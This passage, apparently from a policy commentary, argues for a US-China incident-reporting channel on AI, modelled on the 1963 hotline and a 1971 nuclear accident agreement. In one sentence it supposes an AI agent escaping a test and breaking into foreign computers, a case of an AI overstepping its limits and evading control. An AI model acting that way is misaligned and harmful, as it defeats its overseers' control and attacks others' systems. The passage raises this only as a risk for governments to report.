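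The incident channel is more promising because it requires little and does not depend on inspections. It resembles the 1963 hotline and, more closely, a 1971 US-Soviet agreement that required each side to tell the other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That agreement specified what had to be reported. American and Chinese officials could start by deciding whether they would have to report an AI agent that escapes a test and breaks into foreign computers. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
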